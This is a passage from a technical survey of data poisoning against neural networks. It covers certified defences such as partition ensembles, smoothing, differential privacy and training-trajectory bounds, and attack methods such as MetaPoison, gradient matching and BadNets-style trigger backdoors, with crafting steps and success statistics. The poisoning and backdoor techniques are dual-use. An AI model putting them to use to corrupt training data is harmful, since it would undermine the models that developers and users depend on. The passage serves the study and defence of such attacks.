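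A certificate can never exceed half the number of partitions, so large certificates need many partitions, but more partitions leave each network with less training data. Handwritten digits are easy enough that networks trained on 20 examples each can still produce a correct majority vote when some of them are wrong. On CIFAR-10, 50 partitions reduce accuracy to 70%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network that Summers and Dinneen trained. With those 50 partitions, the prediction for the median test image is guaranteed against nine insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set. This covers only four altered images, because altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion.

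Most of this loss seems to come from learning visual features from too few images. Levine and Feizi also built a version that defends against attackers who can change labels but not images. Because the images can be trusted, one network learns features from all of them without labels, and each partition is used only to train a linear classifier on those features. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, this version is 89.02% accurate and has a median certificate of 392 changed labels. However, an attacker who can alter the images could corrupt the shared features and therefore every vote.

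### Finite Aggregation and later voting schemes

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every vote an attacker can reach currently belongs to the winning class, which is often too pessimistic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) exploits this by splitting the data into k × d small partitions and giving each one to d of k × d networks. Each network still trains on about 1/k of the data. A poisoned example reaches d networks instead of one, but there are d times as many networks, so it reaches the same share of the votes.

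The gain comes from checking how those d networks vote. Measured in votes out of k, a poison in a given partition can narrow the gap between class c and rival c′ by at most

1 + (share of the d networks voting for c) − (share voting for c′)

If d is 4 and two of the networks vote for c, one for c′ and one for a third class, the loss is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation always uses the worst-case value of 2. The certificate is calculated for an attacker who hits the partitions with the largest losses. In the 35-to-15 example, the gap is 20 votes out of 50. If the largest losses are 1.6 each, the attacker needs more than 12 changes to close the gap, up from 10.

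On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Wang and colleagues raised the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified against ten changes from 46.44% to 50.31%, at almost the same clean accuracy. This took 1,600 networks instead of 50. Their largest gain on any dataset was 4.77 percentage points. Partitions are assigned to networks using pseudorandom offsets from a fixed seed, and each network also has a fixed seed, so the certificate also holds if every random choice is published.

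Later schemes still partition the data but change how it is split or how the networks vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) lists several, including Run-off Election, which adds a second round of voting and improves the bounds of both schemes above. The paper also cites the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that such ensembles are close to optimal if their networks learn as much as possible from each example. If the conjecture is correct, larger certificates will have to come mainly from learners that need less data.

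*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partition ensembles as still the state of the art against attackers who can insert arbitrary examples. The paper improves the certificate only for changed labels. Older certificates assume that one changed label is enough to flip a network's vote, whereas the new method calculates how many changes each network withstands. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2 and the runner-up wins ties. The attacker must flip three votes, so the older certificate covers 2 changed labels. If each network withstands 49 changed labels and flips at the 50th, the attacker needs 150 changes, and the new certificate covers 149.

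In one CIFAR-10 experiment, ten partitions gave a median certificate of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions. This shows that a small ensemble can be enough. Levine and Feizi reported a higher median, 392, using the same pretrained features but a different classifier and a stricter definition of the median.

### Bagging and randomised smoothing

Bagging trains each network on its own random subset of the data, so the subsets overlap by chance. Levine and Feizi compare it with partitioning for 60,000 examples, of which each network sees the labels of 50, and an attacker who changes 200 labels. The probability that a network draws at least one changed label is

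1 − C(59,800, 50) / C(60,000, 50) ≈ 15.4%

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With disjoint partitions, the attacker can reach at most 200 × 50 / 60,000 = 16.7% of the networks. The prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than twice this figure, which means a lead of 30.8 percentage points for bagging and 33.3 for partitions.

Bagging therefore looks slightly better in theory, but its 30.8-point margin applies to the vote of infinitely many networks, one for every possible draw, and the victim can only estimate that vote from a sample. In a two-class problem, the winner needs 65.4% of the infinite vote. If 70 of 100 trained networks choose it, the victim can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above about 56%, which is too low for a certificate. With 700 of 1,000 networks, the lower limit rises to 65.5%, which is just enough.

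Wang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation certifies more than 46% of test images against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20. Methods based on random subsets certify less than 40% and 25%, with a 0.1% chance of error, but cover a somewhat broader threat model. That chance of error applies only to a test set of fixed size. For an online service, the probability of at least one false certificate grows with the number of queries.

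An attacker who saw which examples were drawn for each network before poisoning the data could do far more damage than the certificate allows for. Suppose the victim trains 1,000 networks on 50 examples each, again out of 60,000. An example appears in 0.83 training subsets on average, and 200 poisons placed without knowledge of the draw reach the training subsets of about 154 networks. But by chance, about 100 examples appear in five or more subsets and about 520 in exactly four. An attacker who changes the 200 most widely used examples reaches about 600 networks, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote if each of them flips. The vote over infinitely many networks would hardly change, but the victim's answer comes from only these 1,000.

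The victim could certify a published draw by counting how many networks are trained on each example. Finite Aggregation in effect does this with a draw that spreads examples evenly. Wang and colleagues show that, as d grows, Finite Aggregation approaches a form of bagging in which each example enters each subset independently with probability 1/k.

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues published a version in 2020 that defends against changed labels. Each label flips at random with a fixed probability, and the prediction is the consensus over all the noisy datasets that could result. Changing a few real labels alters the probabilities of those datasets only slightly, so the consensus also changes only slightly. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the consensus exactly, so their certificate has no sampling error and there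 is no random draw for an attacker to see. Levine and Feizi report that the median certificate covers 175 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

Deep networks do not allow this calculation, so the victim has to train many of them on different noisy copies of the whole dataset. Weber and colleagues did this by adding noise to the images. Their certificate limits the distortion summed over every pixel of every training image, and the largest limit they reported, for 13,007 images of two digits, was 2 pixels. An attacker who knew the noise in each copy could fit the poison to those copies and change the finite vote while barely changing the theoretical average.

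### Differentially private training

Under the definition of differential privacy in Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, a randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

for every pair of datasets A and B that differ in one example and every set S of outcomes. Here e is about 2.718, ε limits the influence of an example, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, caps the gradient of each training example and adds random noise to every update.

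To turn this into a bound on poisoning, let S be the set of models that misclassify the attacker's target. Replacing b examples amounts to b single-example changes, so when δ = 0 the probability of this error grows by a factor of at most e^(bε). If ε = 0.1 and clean training misclassifies the target in 1% of runs, ten poisons can raise this to at most 2.7%, and 30 poisons to at most 20%. The bound passes 100%, and so becomes useless, at 47 poisons, or at five if ε = 1.

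This is a direct upper bound on the retraining success rate for a single network trained on all the data. But every probability in the definition is over the training noise, so the bound holds only if the attacker chooses the poison without knowing that noise.

A victim who runs DP-SGD with a predictable seed loses the guarantee, because an attacker could reproduce the noise and choose poisoned data to exploit it. The cap on gradients would still limit each poison's effect on a single update, but without the noise the privacy theorem gives no bound for the whole run. Deep Partition Aggregation uses seeds that anyone can guess, but its guarantee does not depend on keeping them secret.

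### Bounding the training run itself

Trajectory certificates leave the training method almost unchanged and bound the final weights an attacker could produce. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) starts from the known initial weights and keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. For every mini-batch, it bounds the gradient over all permitted poisonings of the batch and all weights within the current limits, then updates the limits. After training, a prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of its class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

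With a batch of 100 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients capped between −1 and 1, one replaced example contributes between −0.01 and 0.01 to the average gradient, so it can move a weight by up to 0.001 in either direction. The gap between the weight's upper and lower limits therefore grows by 0.002 per step, reaching 0.2 after 100 steps. In practice it grows faster, because uncertainty about the weights makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain too.

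Sosnin and colleagues compute their certificate for fixed initial weights and a fixed batch order, and assume the attacker knows both. Publishing the seed therefore does not weaken the certificate, but the certificate holds only for that seed. A victim who retrains with another seed has to compute new bounds, which may give a different answer. Bounds that started wide enough to cover every likely set of initial weights would probably be useless from the first step.

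The method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Its bounds assume the worst case for every weight at once, which no real poison can achieve, and they loosen with more epochs, deeper networks and more classes. The attacker's budget is also a number of poisons per batch. On MNIST with changed labels, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their certificates beat those of Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 3,000 networks.

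Other methods give tighter bounds but require more computation. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) calculates each training step exactly and simplifies only the range of weights passed from one step to the next, because simple interval arithmetic often makes the bounds diverge. *FullCert* (2024) bounds attacks on the training data and the test input together. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* encodes the whole training run and the final prediction as one optimisation problem, whose solution gives the best possible attack and proves that no better one exists. The method assumes that each poisoned example takes the original's place in the batch order, and it has achieved exact certification only for small linear models. Its guarantees apply to a specific seed, and the paper notes that the earlier trajectory methods make the same assumption.

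Mohgaonkar and colleagues average over the initial weights instead. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a network's output on two inputs responds to changes in the weights, averaged over random initial weights. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel and the training labels determine the trained model's predictions, so the seed has no effect. In their simplest case, with two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of a weighted vote:

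y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ

where yᵢ is the label of training example i and Qᵢ its kernel value with the test input. The best attack flips the labels of the largest supporting terms first. If the terms are 3, 3, 2, 1 and −2, the sum is 7. Flipping the first label lowers it to 1 and flipping the second to −5, so the exact certificate is one changed label.

The output of a real, finite-width network differs from the kernel's by an amount of order ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. This expression falls only from 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.09 at 10,000, and it omits an unknown constant factor. A certificate that is exact for the infinite network may therefore fail for a real one when the vote is close. The certificate also does not measure how much an attacker would gain from knowing a real network's initial weights.

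### Computing costs and unused safety margins

Partition ensembles often use most of their compute after training, because every prediction requires running all the networks. Levine and Feizi trained fifty networks on CIFAR-10 in about 75 minutes of computing on one GPU, since each network trained on only 1,000 images. At the same speed, the 1,600 networks of Finite Aggregation would take about 40 hours to train.

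Wang and Feizi reduced this computation by making each network narrower as the number of partitions grows. On a small-image version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images, training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours in total, against 5.3 hours for one full-size network. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took the 16 networks 119 seconds, against 15 for the full-size network, or 78 against 14 with larger batches. However, 16 votes can certify robustness to at most eight insertions or deletions, a tiny fraction of the training set.

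Real attacks may need far more poisons than the number the certificates guarantee robustness against. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an attack that altered 10% of the human-preference data for a small language model. When the target was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time on a single model but only 1.56% of the time on a vote of 20 models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) transferred an attack from a single surrogate model to a partition ensemble and found it mostly ineffective, but the attack was not designed for an ensemble. An attack that accounts for the partitions and the voting rule could do better, and the paper describes developing one as an open problem. Without such an attack, it is unclear how much of the gap between the certified number of poisons and the number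 a successful attack needs reflects real robustness.

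## Experiments with altered images and victims trained from scratch

Certificates give the minimum number of poisons an attacker would need. Researchers measure what an attacker can achieve with a given number of poisons by building an attack, training victims on the poisoned data and counting how often the attack works. Clean-label targeted poisoning of a network trained from scratch is one of the hardest tasks for an attacker who knows none of the training randomness.

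### Poisoning as a nested optimisation problem

The attacker wants the victim to give a target image a wrong label of the attacker's choice. Let X be the altered training images and θ(X) the weights that the victim reaches by training on them together with the clean data. The attacker's problem is then

minimise over X: L_adv(θ(X)), where θ(X) minimises L_train(θ; X)

L_train is the victim's ordinary training loss. L_adv, the adversarial loss, is low when the trained network gives the target the attacker's label. This is called bilevel optimisation because the attacker's minimisation problem contains the victim's. The attacker controls only X, and X affects L_adv only through the victim's training.

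This formula treats the trained weights as a function of the data alone. For a network trained from scratch, they also depend on the random choices r. Under private randomness, the attacker's problem becomes

minimise over X: average over r of L_adv(θ(X, r))

Huang and colleagues describe this objective as an expectation over initial weights and over the paths that stochastic gradient descent may take.

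If L_adv were 1 for a failed attack and 0 for a successful one, its average would be one minus the retraining success rate. But an attacker who adjusts pixels by following a gradient needs a loss that changes smoothly. Huang and colleagues use, in essence, the highest score of any other class minus the score of the attacker's class, so a negative value means success. A low average of this loss does not guarantee a high success rate. Suppose one poison has losses of −10, 1 and 1 on three seeds, and another has −1, −1 and 0.5. The first has the lower average, −2.7 against −0.5, but it works on only one seed, while the second works on two. So the attacker still has to test the finished poisons on fresh models.

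Solving the problem exactly is impractical because the attacker would have to trace the effect of every poison pixel through a whole training run, which has about 100,000 steps in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and repeat this for many values of r. Huang and colleagues found that the simpler method of training one surrogate and adjusting the images until they work on it produces poisons that overfit to that surrogate's weights at that epoch. These poisons did not have the intended effect on networks with new initial weights. The effect of a pixel on training depends on the current weights, and 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million adjustable numbers, so an attacker who uses only one network can easily find changes that depend on its particular weights.

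### MetaPoison

Huang and colleagues' attack, MetaPoison, approximates the average over r with a changing set of surrogates:

1. Train 24 surrogates to different stages, the first for one epoch, the second for two, and so on.
2. Copy each surrogate's weights, take two training steps on data that includes the current poisons, and measure the adversarial loss.
3. Average this loss over all 24 surrogates and adjust the poison pixels to lower it, within the limits on visible change.
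4. Train every surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Any surrogate that has passed the final stage starts again from new random weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 60 rounds of adjustment.

For one surrogate with weights θ₀, the look-ahead in steps 2 and 3 is

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇L_train(θ₀; X)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇L_train(θ₁; X)

X ← X − β ∇L_adv(θ₂)

where the last gradient is taken with respect to the poison pixels, and α and β are step sizes. The staggered stages prepare the poisons for a victim who may meet them at any point in training. New initial weights prevent them from depending on the 24 original starting points. During the 60 rounds, each surrogate restarts two or three times.

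Two look-ahead steps cover very little of a 100,000-step run, and they were not enough to change the target's label. In a test with a 10% budget, the average adversarial loss on the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 crafting rounds, then levelled off well above zero. The poisons still worked on victims, because a victim trains on them in every epoch and their small effects accumulate. Their effect on fresh victims kept growing for up to 200 rounds, long after the surrogate loss had stopped falling. The surrogate loss is therefore a poor predictor of how well the poisons will work.

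Extending the look-ahead beyond two steps made little difference. One step produced weaker poisons, two to nine steps gave about the same result, and twelve steps did slightly better. Huang and colleagues suggest that numerical errors accumulate over long look-aheads, and that a short look-ahead discourages overfitting to a particular run.

The main results come from ten target images for each pair of classes and six victims per target, each trained with its own seed. At a budget of 1%, the success rate was between 40% and 90% for every architecture and class pair tested. It was 72% on ResNet20, a 20-layer network, when the altered images were dogs and the target was a bird. Success rates fell most steeply as the budget dropped from 1% to 0.1%. Feature collision, an older method that makes altered images resemble the target in a known network's internal features, never succeeded in this setting.

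The poisons also do not depend on each other. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons and drew smaller subsets from them for their main tests. A random 500 of these worked better than 500 made as a complete set. This helps an outside attacker, who cannot be sure that a scraper will collect every file.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, support the use of many surrogates. Poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at about 24. The evidence for giving the surrogates new random weights at each restart is weaker. The success rate was 60% with new weights and 51% with the original ones, over 100 victim runs. If each figure rests on 100 runs, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. A small effect would not be surprising, since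 the 24 surrogates already start from different weights.

Huang and colleagues then varied other things the attacker did not know about the victim's training. Large changes to the learning rate or batch size reduced success somewhat, as did data augmentation, which they had left off by default. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, including VGG13, but poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. One possible reason is that VGG13 has no batch normalisation, a rescaling of signals inside the network that may keep poisons from overfitting.

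The attacker knew least in the test on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded images without revealing its architecture or settings. Huang and colleagues used poisons made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models on the service, two for each of ten target birds. The success rate was just above 15% at a poison budget of 0.5%. This shows that the attack can work on an unknown system, but 20 models give only a rough estimate of how often.

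### Gradient matching

MetaPoison takes a lot of computation because it keeps training its surrogates. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put this at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. They proposed gradient matching, which takes less computation and needs only one trained network.

If an attacker could add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label, the victim would learn that label directly. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter other images so that they push the weights in the same direction. Let g_target be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and g_poison the sum of the gradients on the poisons with their own, correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisons to minimise

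1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ × ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with gradients g_target = (3, 4) and g_poison = (4, 3). The cosine similarity between them is 24/25, or 0.96. A training step on the poisons with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by −0.04 and −0.03. This also lowers the loss on the mislabelled target by about 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.24, although the victim never trained on the target.

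Geiping and colleagues prove that a victim's ordinary training lowers the adversarial loss if the steps are small enough and the gradients of the training and adversarial losses stay aligned. The theorem does not guarantee this alignment. The attacker aligns the gradients at the weights of one surrogate, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets. The evidence that the alignment carries over is experimental. The average cosine between the gradients stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, but became negative after the first phase in a clean one.

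Several techniques make the poisons more reliable. The attacker can run the optimisation from several random starting perturbations (eight in these experiments) and keep the set of poisons with the best alignment. The attacker can also randomly crop, shift and flip the poisons while making them, as the victim's augmentation will, or match gradients on several surrogates at once.

Geiping and colleagues tested these measures on CIFAR-10, altering up to 1% of the training images and changing pixel values by up to 16. They drew ten random cases, each with its own target, classes and images to alter, and trained eight new victims per case. With one surrogate and no augmentation on either side, the attack succeeded on all 80 victims. When only the victim used augmentation, success fell to 32.5%. Using eight surrogates raised it to 78.75%, while simulating the augmentation with a single surrogate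 raised it to 91.25%.

Poisons made on a single surrogate therefore don't always overfit to it, although they did in MetaPoison. Whether they overfit depends on the objective that the attacker optimises. In these tests, unknown initial weights and an unknown data order did not stop the attack, while unanticipated augmentation stopped it two times out of three. However, augmentation not only adds randomness but also moves and removes the pixels that the attacker has adjusted.

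Under the same budget on ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs and MetaPoison in 42.5%. Two objectives based on feature collision succeeded in less than 4%.

Needing less computation made it possible to attack ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. Geiping and colleagues made the poisons in under four GPU-hours, using a public pretrained network as the surrogate, and estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days. The attack succeeded in 80% of cases on ResNet-18 with 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 per pixel. They trained one victim per ImageNet case, so the 80% is a success rate across about ten different poisoned datasets, not a measure of how often any one of them would succeed if the victim were retrained.

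They did repeat the training in their AutoML test, uploading one poisoned version of ImageNet and training five models on it. The attacker's label was among the five most likely answers for every model, but it was the top answer for only one.

### Known and unknown initial weights

In the test without augmentation, the attack worked on every victim, so not knowing the seed cannot have lowered its success rate. In the other tests, the success rates alone do not show how much not knowing the seed reduced them. Measuring that requires a paired experiment that runs the same attack with known and with unknown initial weights.

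Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, ran one such pair. Their attack starts from a model the attacker wants the victim to learn. It then adds poisons one at a time, choosing the example on which the current model's loss most exceeds the desired model's. They prove that this works for convex models, such as regularised linear classifiers, where training has a single best solution and the starting point does not matter.

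In an appendix, they tried the attack on a small three-layer network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, aiming to make it read 1s as 7s. Results varied so much from run to run that they stopped using mini-batches and trained on the whole dataset at every step. This left the initial weights as the main source of randomness.

The attack easily beat a baseline that flips labels at random when the attacker knew the initial weights. Without that knowledge, it still beat the baseline but was less effective, and its results varied widely over ten seeds. Suya and colleagues explain that some initial weights already make the model prone to misreading 1s, so fewer poisons are needed. The attack used mislabelled digits. It did not average over surrogates, so the experiment shows how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the initial weights and does nothing to compensate.

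The second comparison comes from research on privacy. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning to check how much a single example can influence DP-SGD, the private training method that clips gradients and adds noise. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data containing k copies of a poison, and applied a test that tries to tell the two groups apart by the models' output on the poison. If the test flags a share p₁ of the poisoned models and p₀ of the clean ones, then with δ = 0 the true privacy parameter is at least

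ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k

The lower bound on ε uses a lower confidence limit for p₁ and an upper one for p₀ to allow for sampling error. With 500 models of each kind, this bound cannot exceed 4.54, even if the test makes no mistakes.

The table gives the bounds for a small network trained to tell T-shirts from trousers, with gradients clipped at 1. "Usual spread" means the standard random initialisation. A higher bound means the poison has a more detectable effect on the model.

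| Privacy guarantee (ε) | Fixed initial weights | Half the usual spread | Usual spread | Twice the usual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| none (no noise added) | 4.54 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Without added noise, the test was perfect when every model started from the same weights. With ordinary random initial weights, the bound fell to 0.42, which means each copy of the poison raised the chance of being flagged by a factor of only about 1.5. At other clipping levels, the bound was between 0.10 and 0.79. Accuracy on the training data was 96–98% in every setting, so random initial weights made the poison harder to detect with no visible loss of training accuracy. The initial weights mattered much less when the training noise was heavy, as in the first row.

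The effect was also smaller on a dataset of shopping records, where training ran for 100 epochs with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights. The bound without noise was still 3.08 with the usual random start. At a guarantee of ε = 4, changing the spread of the random start made almost no difference. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the training settings, which leave less trace of the starting point.

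These audits confirm that random initial weights can mask a poison's effect, but they don't test the full value of knowing the seed. Jagielski and colleagues derive the poison image from the training data, using the direction in which the images vary least, and don't fit it to the initial weights. Fixing those weights therefore only removes variation that would otherwise hide the effect. An attacker who tailored the poison to known weights might gain more.

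Later auditors chose the initial weights themselves. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) started training from worst-case initial weights. For models with a guarantee of ε = 10, they measured values of 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST images and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Earlier audits had come that close to the guarantee only when the auditor could look inside the model and insert arbitrary gradients.

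### Retests under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some papers had tested attacks with a single set of initial weights or on a single target. Their benchmark for training from scratch runs 100 trials, each with a new target, new classes and new images to alter. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change 500 images by at most 8 per pixel. The attacker has a ResNet-18 to work with, and the score is averaged over three victims: a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11. All three victims start from random weights and use augmentation.

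Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of these tests. The five other attacks, most of them designed for fine-tuning, succeeded in 0.67% to 2.67%. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, gradient matching reached 32%, and Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, reached 44%. The two TinyImageNet rates come from 25 trials each and have standard errors of nearly ten percentage points, so they do not establish which attack is better.

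Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark themselves and reported success by architecture:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Their 29.67% success rate with one surrogate is far below the 90% from their own tests and close to Schwarzschild and colleagues' 26%. The benchmark halves the permitted pixel change, which explains part of the drop. On ResNet-18 alone, the rate fell from 90% to 45%. Adding three more ResNet-18 surrogates, which covers more random starts, raises success on ResNet-18 by ten points but not on VGG11. Adding surrogates with the VGG11 architecture raises success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. In this benchmark, not knowing the architecture hindered the attacker more than not knowing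 the seed.

### How many retrainings are enough

A researcher measuring the retraining success rate of a targeted attack should count a run as a success only if the target receives the attacker's label, because other errors may have nothing to do with the poison. Clean models are a necessary control, since some may give the target the attacker's label without any poisoning. Huang and colleagues trained 72 unpoisoned networks for one target bird, and none classified it as a dog.

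A few successes prove less than they seem to. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in n runs is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Jagielski and colleagues used in their audits, finds the lowest p that is still compatible with the result. For a two-sided 95% interval, this is the p for which pⁿ = 0.025:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

If a poison succeeds in all ten of ten runs, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.025^(1/10), or about 69%. With three successes in three runs, the lower limit is only about 29%, so that result does not rule out a poison that fails most of the time. The table shows the full interval for several outcomes.

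| Successes | Retrainings | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 29–100% |
| 8 | 8 | 63–100% |
| 10 | 10 | 69–100% |
| 0 | 10 | 0–31% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5–72% |
| 4 | 8 | 16–84% |
| 50 | 100 | 40–60% |

The fifth row corresponds to Geiping and colleagues' AutoML test, so that test is compatible with almost any success rate. A researcher would need 36 successes in a row to show that a poison works at least 90% of the time, and 72 to show that it works at least 95% of the time. Few laboratories would use that much computing to test one poisoned dataset on ImageNet-sized networks.

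### Variation across seeds and across targets

More runs do not help much if the researcher mixes up variation between targets with variation between training seeds. Suppose an attack is tested on ten targets, with eight victims each, and succeeds in 40 of the 80 runs, a rate of 50%. It might have worked on four victims for every target, in which case the seed decides the outcome. The same rate would result if it worked on all eight victims for five targets and on none for the other five, in which case the target decides the outcome and the seed is irrelevant.

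In the first case, no preparation can remove the role of chance, but in the second, the attacker can train a few surrogate models on the poisoned data and learn in advance whether the attack can succeed on this particular target.

It also changes the standard error. Treating the 80 runs as independent gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. In the second case, this is far too small, because the experiment sampled only ten targets, and the standard error across them is 16.7 points. Geiping and colleagues therefore average the eight runs for each target, then calculate the standard error from the ten averages.

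The published standard errors can be used to estimate whether success varied mainly because of the cases or the random seeds. When the victim used unanticipated augmentation, the success rate was 32.5% with a standard error of 12.27 points, which implies that the rates of the ten cases had a standard deviation of about 39 points. If all ten had had the same true rate, chance variation across eight seeds would have produced a standard deviation of only about 17 points, so most of the variation came from the cases. In the comparison where gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, the standard deviation was 12 points, and chance alone would have produced 11, so the cases differed hardly more than chance would predict.

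Huang and colleagues measured variation across seeds for a single target, a bird image. They made six sets of 500 poisoned dog images, using a different random seed for the attacker's optimisation in each, and trained 300 victims on each set. About half the victims misclassified the bird, and the results for the six sets were nearly identical, so the attack's success depended on the victim's seed and hardly at all on the attacker's. Success rates varied widely across 20 target aeroplane images, and the choice of image mattered more than the choice of classes.

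Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this variation in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes classified as each of the nine other classes, and tested all 900 attacks on eight new victims each. They call their attacker white-box because it knows the data, architecture and training method, but the victims' initial weights are still random. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely, with 58.67% of the attacks working on all eight victims and 17.44% working on less than 40% of them.

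Eight retrainings are too few to show that the first group always works. A poison with a true success rate of 90% has a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times. But the group is so large that the seed probably matters little for many of these targets.

Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, without running an attack, which images are easy targets. They trained 100 clean models from different initial weights and scored each test image by how often it received its correct label, averaged over all models and all 40 epochs. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, in 72,000 runs altogether. Among aeroplanes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the highest-scoring images and 93.83% of the time on the lowest-scoring ones.

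This connects an attack's success to the ordinary instability of training. Summers and Dinneen's clean models disagreed on about one test image in ten. Such images should be the easiest to poison, because small changes in training already alter their predicted labels.

The contrast between easy and hard images is probably somewhat exaggerated. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and attacker's label, the clean model already gave the attacker's label, so the attack would have counted as a success without any poison. Xu and colleagues removed these cases from a later analysis, but the total of 72,000 runs includes them. They most likely fall among the images that clean models often get wrong. The score also predicts attack success only weakly for typical images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet,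 the score did not predict success consistently.

The gap between easy and hard targets also depends on the poisoning budget. For target images of dogs, gradient matching with 1% of the data succeeded more than 96% of the time on both easy and hard images. With 0.1%, it succeeded 26% of the time on the images that clean models classify most reliably and 66% of the time on those they classify least reliably. A study with a large budget can therefore miss differences that would matter to an attacker who can place only a few files. Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets instead of an average over random ones.

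The attacks have changed less than the way researchers evaluate them. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed method for cleaning poisoned data, still uses gradient matching, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope as its representative clean-label attacks. Good evaluation practice is not yet universal, however. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses one fixed random seed throughout to make its results reproducible, but the results don't show how often the attacks would work with a different seed. Running the experiments with a published list of seeds would keep them just as reproducible and would also measure that variation.

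## Experiments with trigger backdoors, from image classifiers to language models

A backdoor attack is easier than an attack that targets a single unaltered image, because the victim model only has to learn to associate the trigger with a certain output. If many poisoned examples show this association, almost any training run should learn it, whatever the seed.

Backdoor papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs for which one trained model gives the attacker's output. The retraining success rate is the share of retrained models on which the attack succeeds, so it needs a cut-off for success. Suppose three retrained models have attack success rates of 24%, 48% and 84%. The average is 52%, but only one of the three models passes a cut-off of 50%.

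### BadNets and the repeated link

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first tried their attack on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was a small bright mark in one corner of the image, and they tested all 90 pairs of a true digit and the wrong digit the attacker wanted the network to output. On test images with the mark, every network output the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time, and the error rate on unmarked images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

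A linear classifier shows why the seed should matter little here. Let p be the probability that the model gives the attacker's class, and w the weight on a pixel inside the mark. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every unaltered image, so the pixel's value x is 0 in clean images and 1 in marked ones. With the usual logistic loss, one training step on one image labelled with the attacker's class changes the weight by

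w ← w + α(1 − p)x

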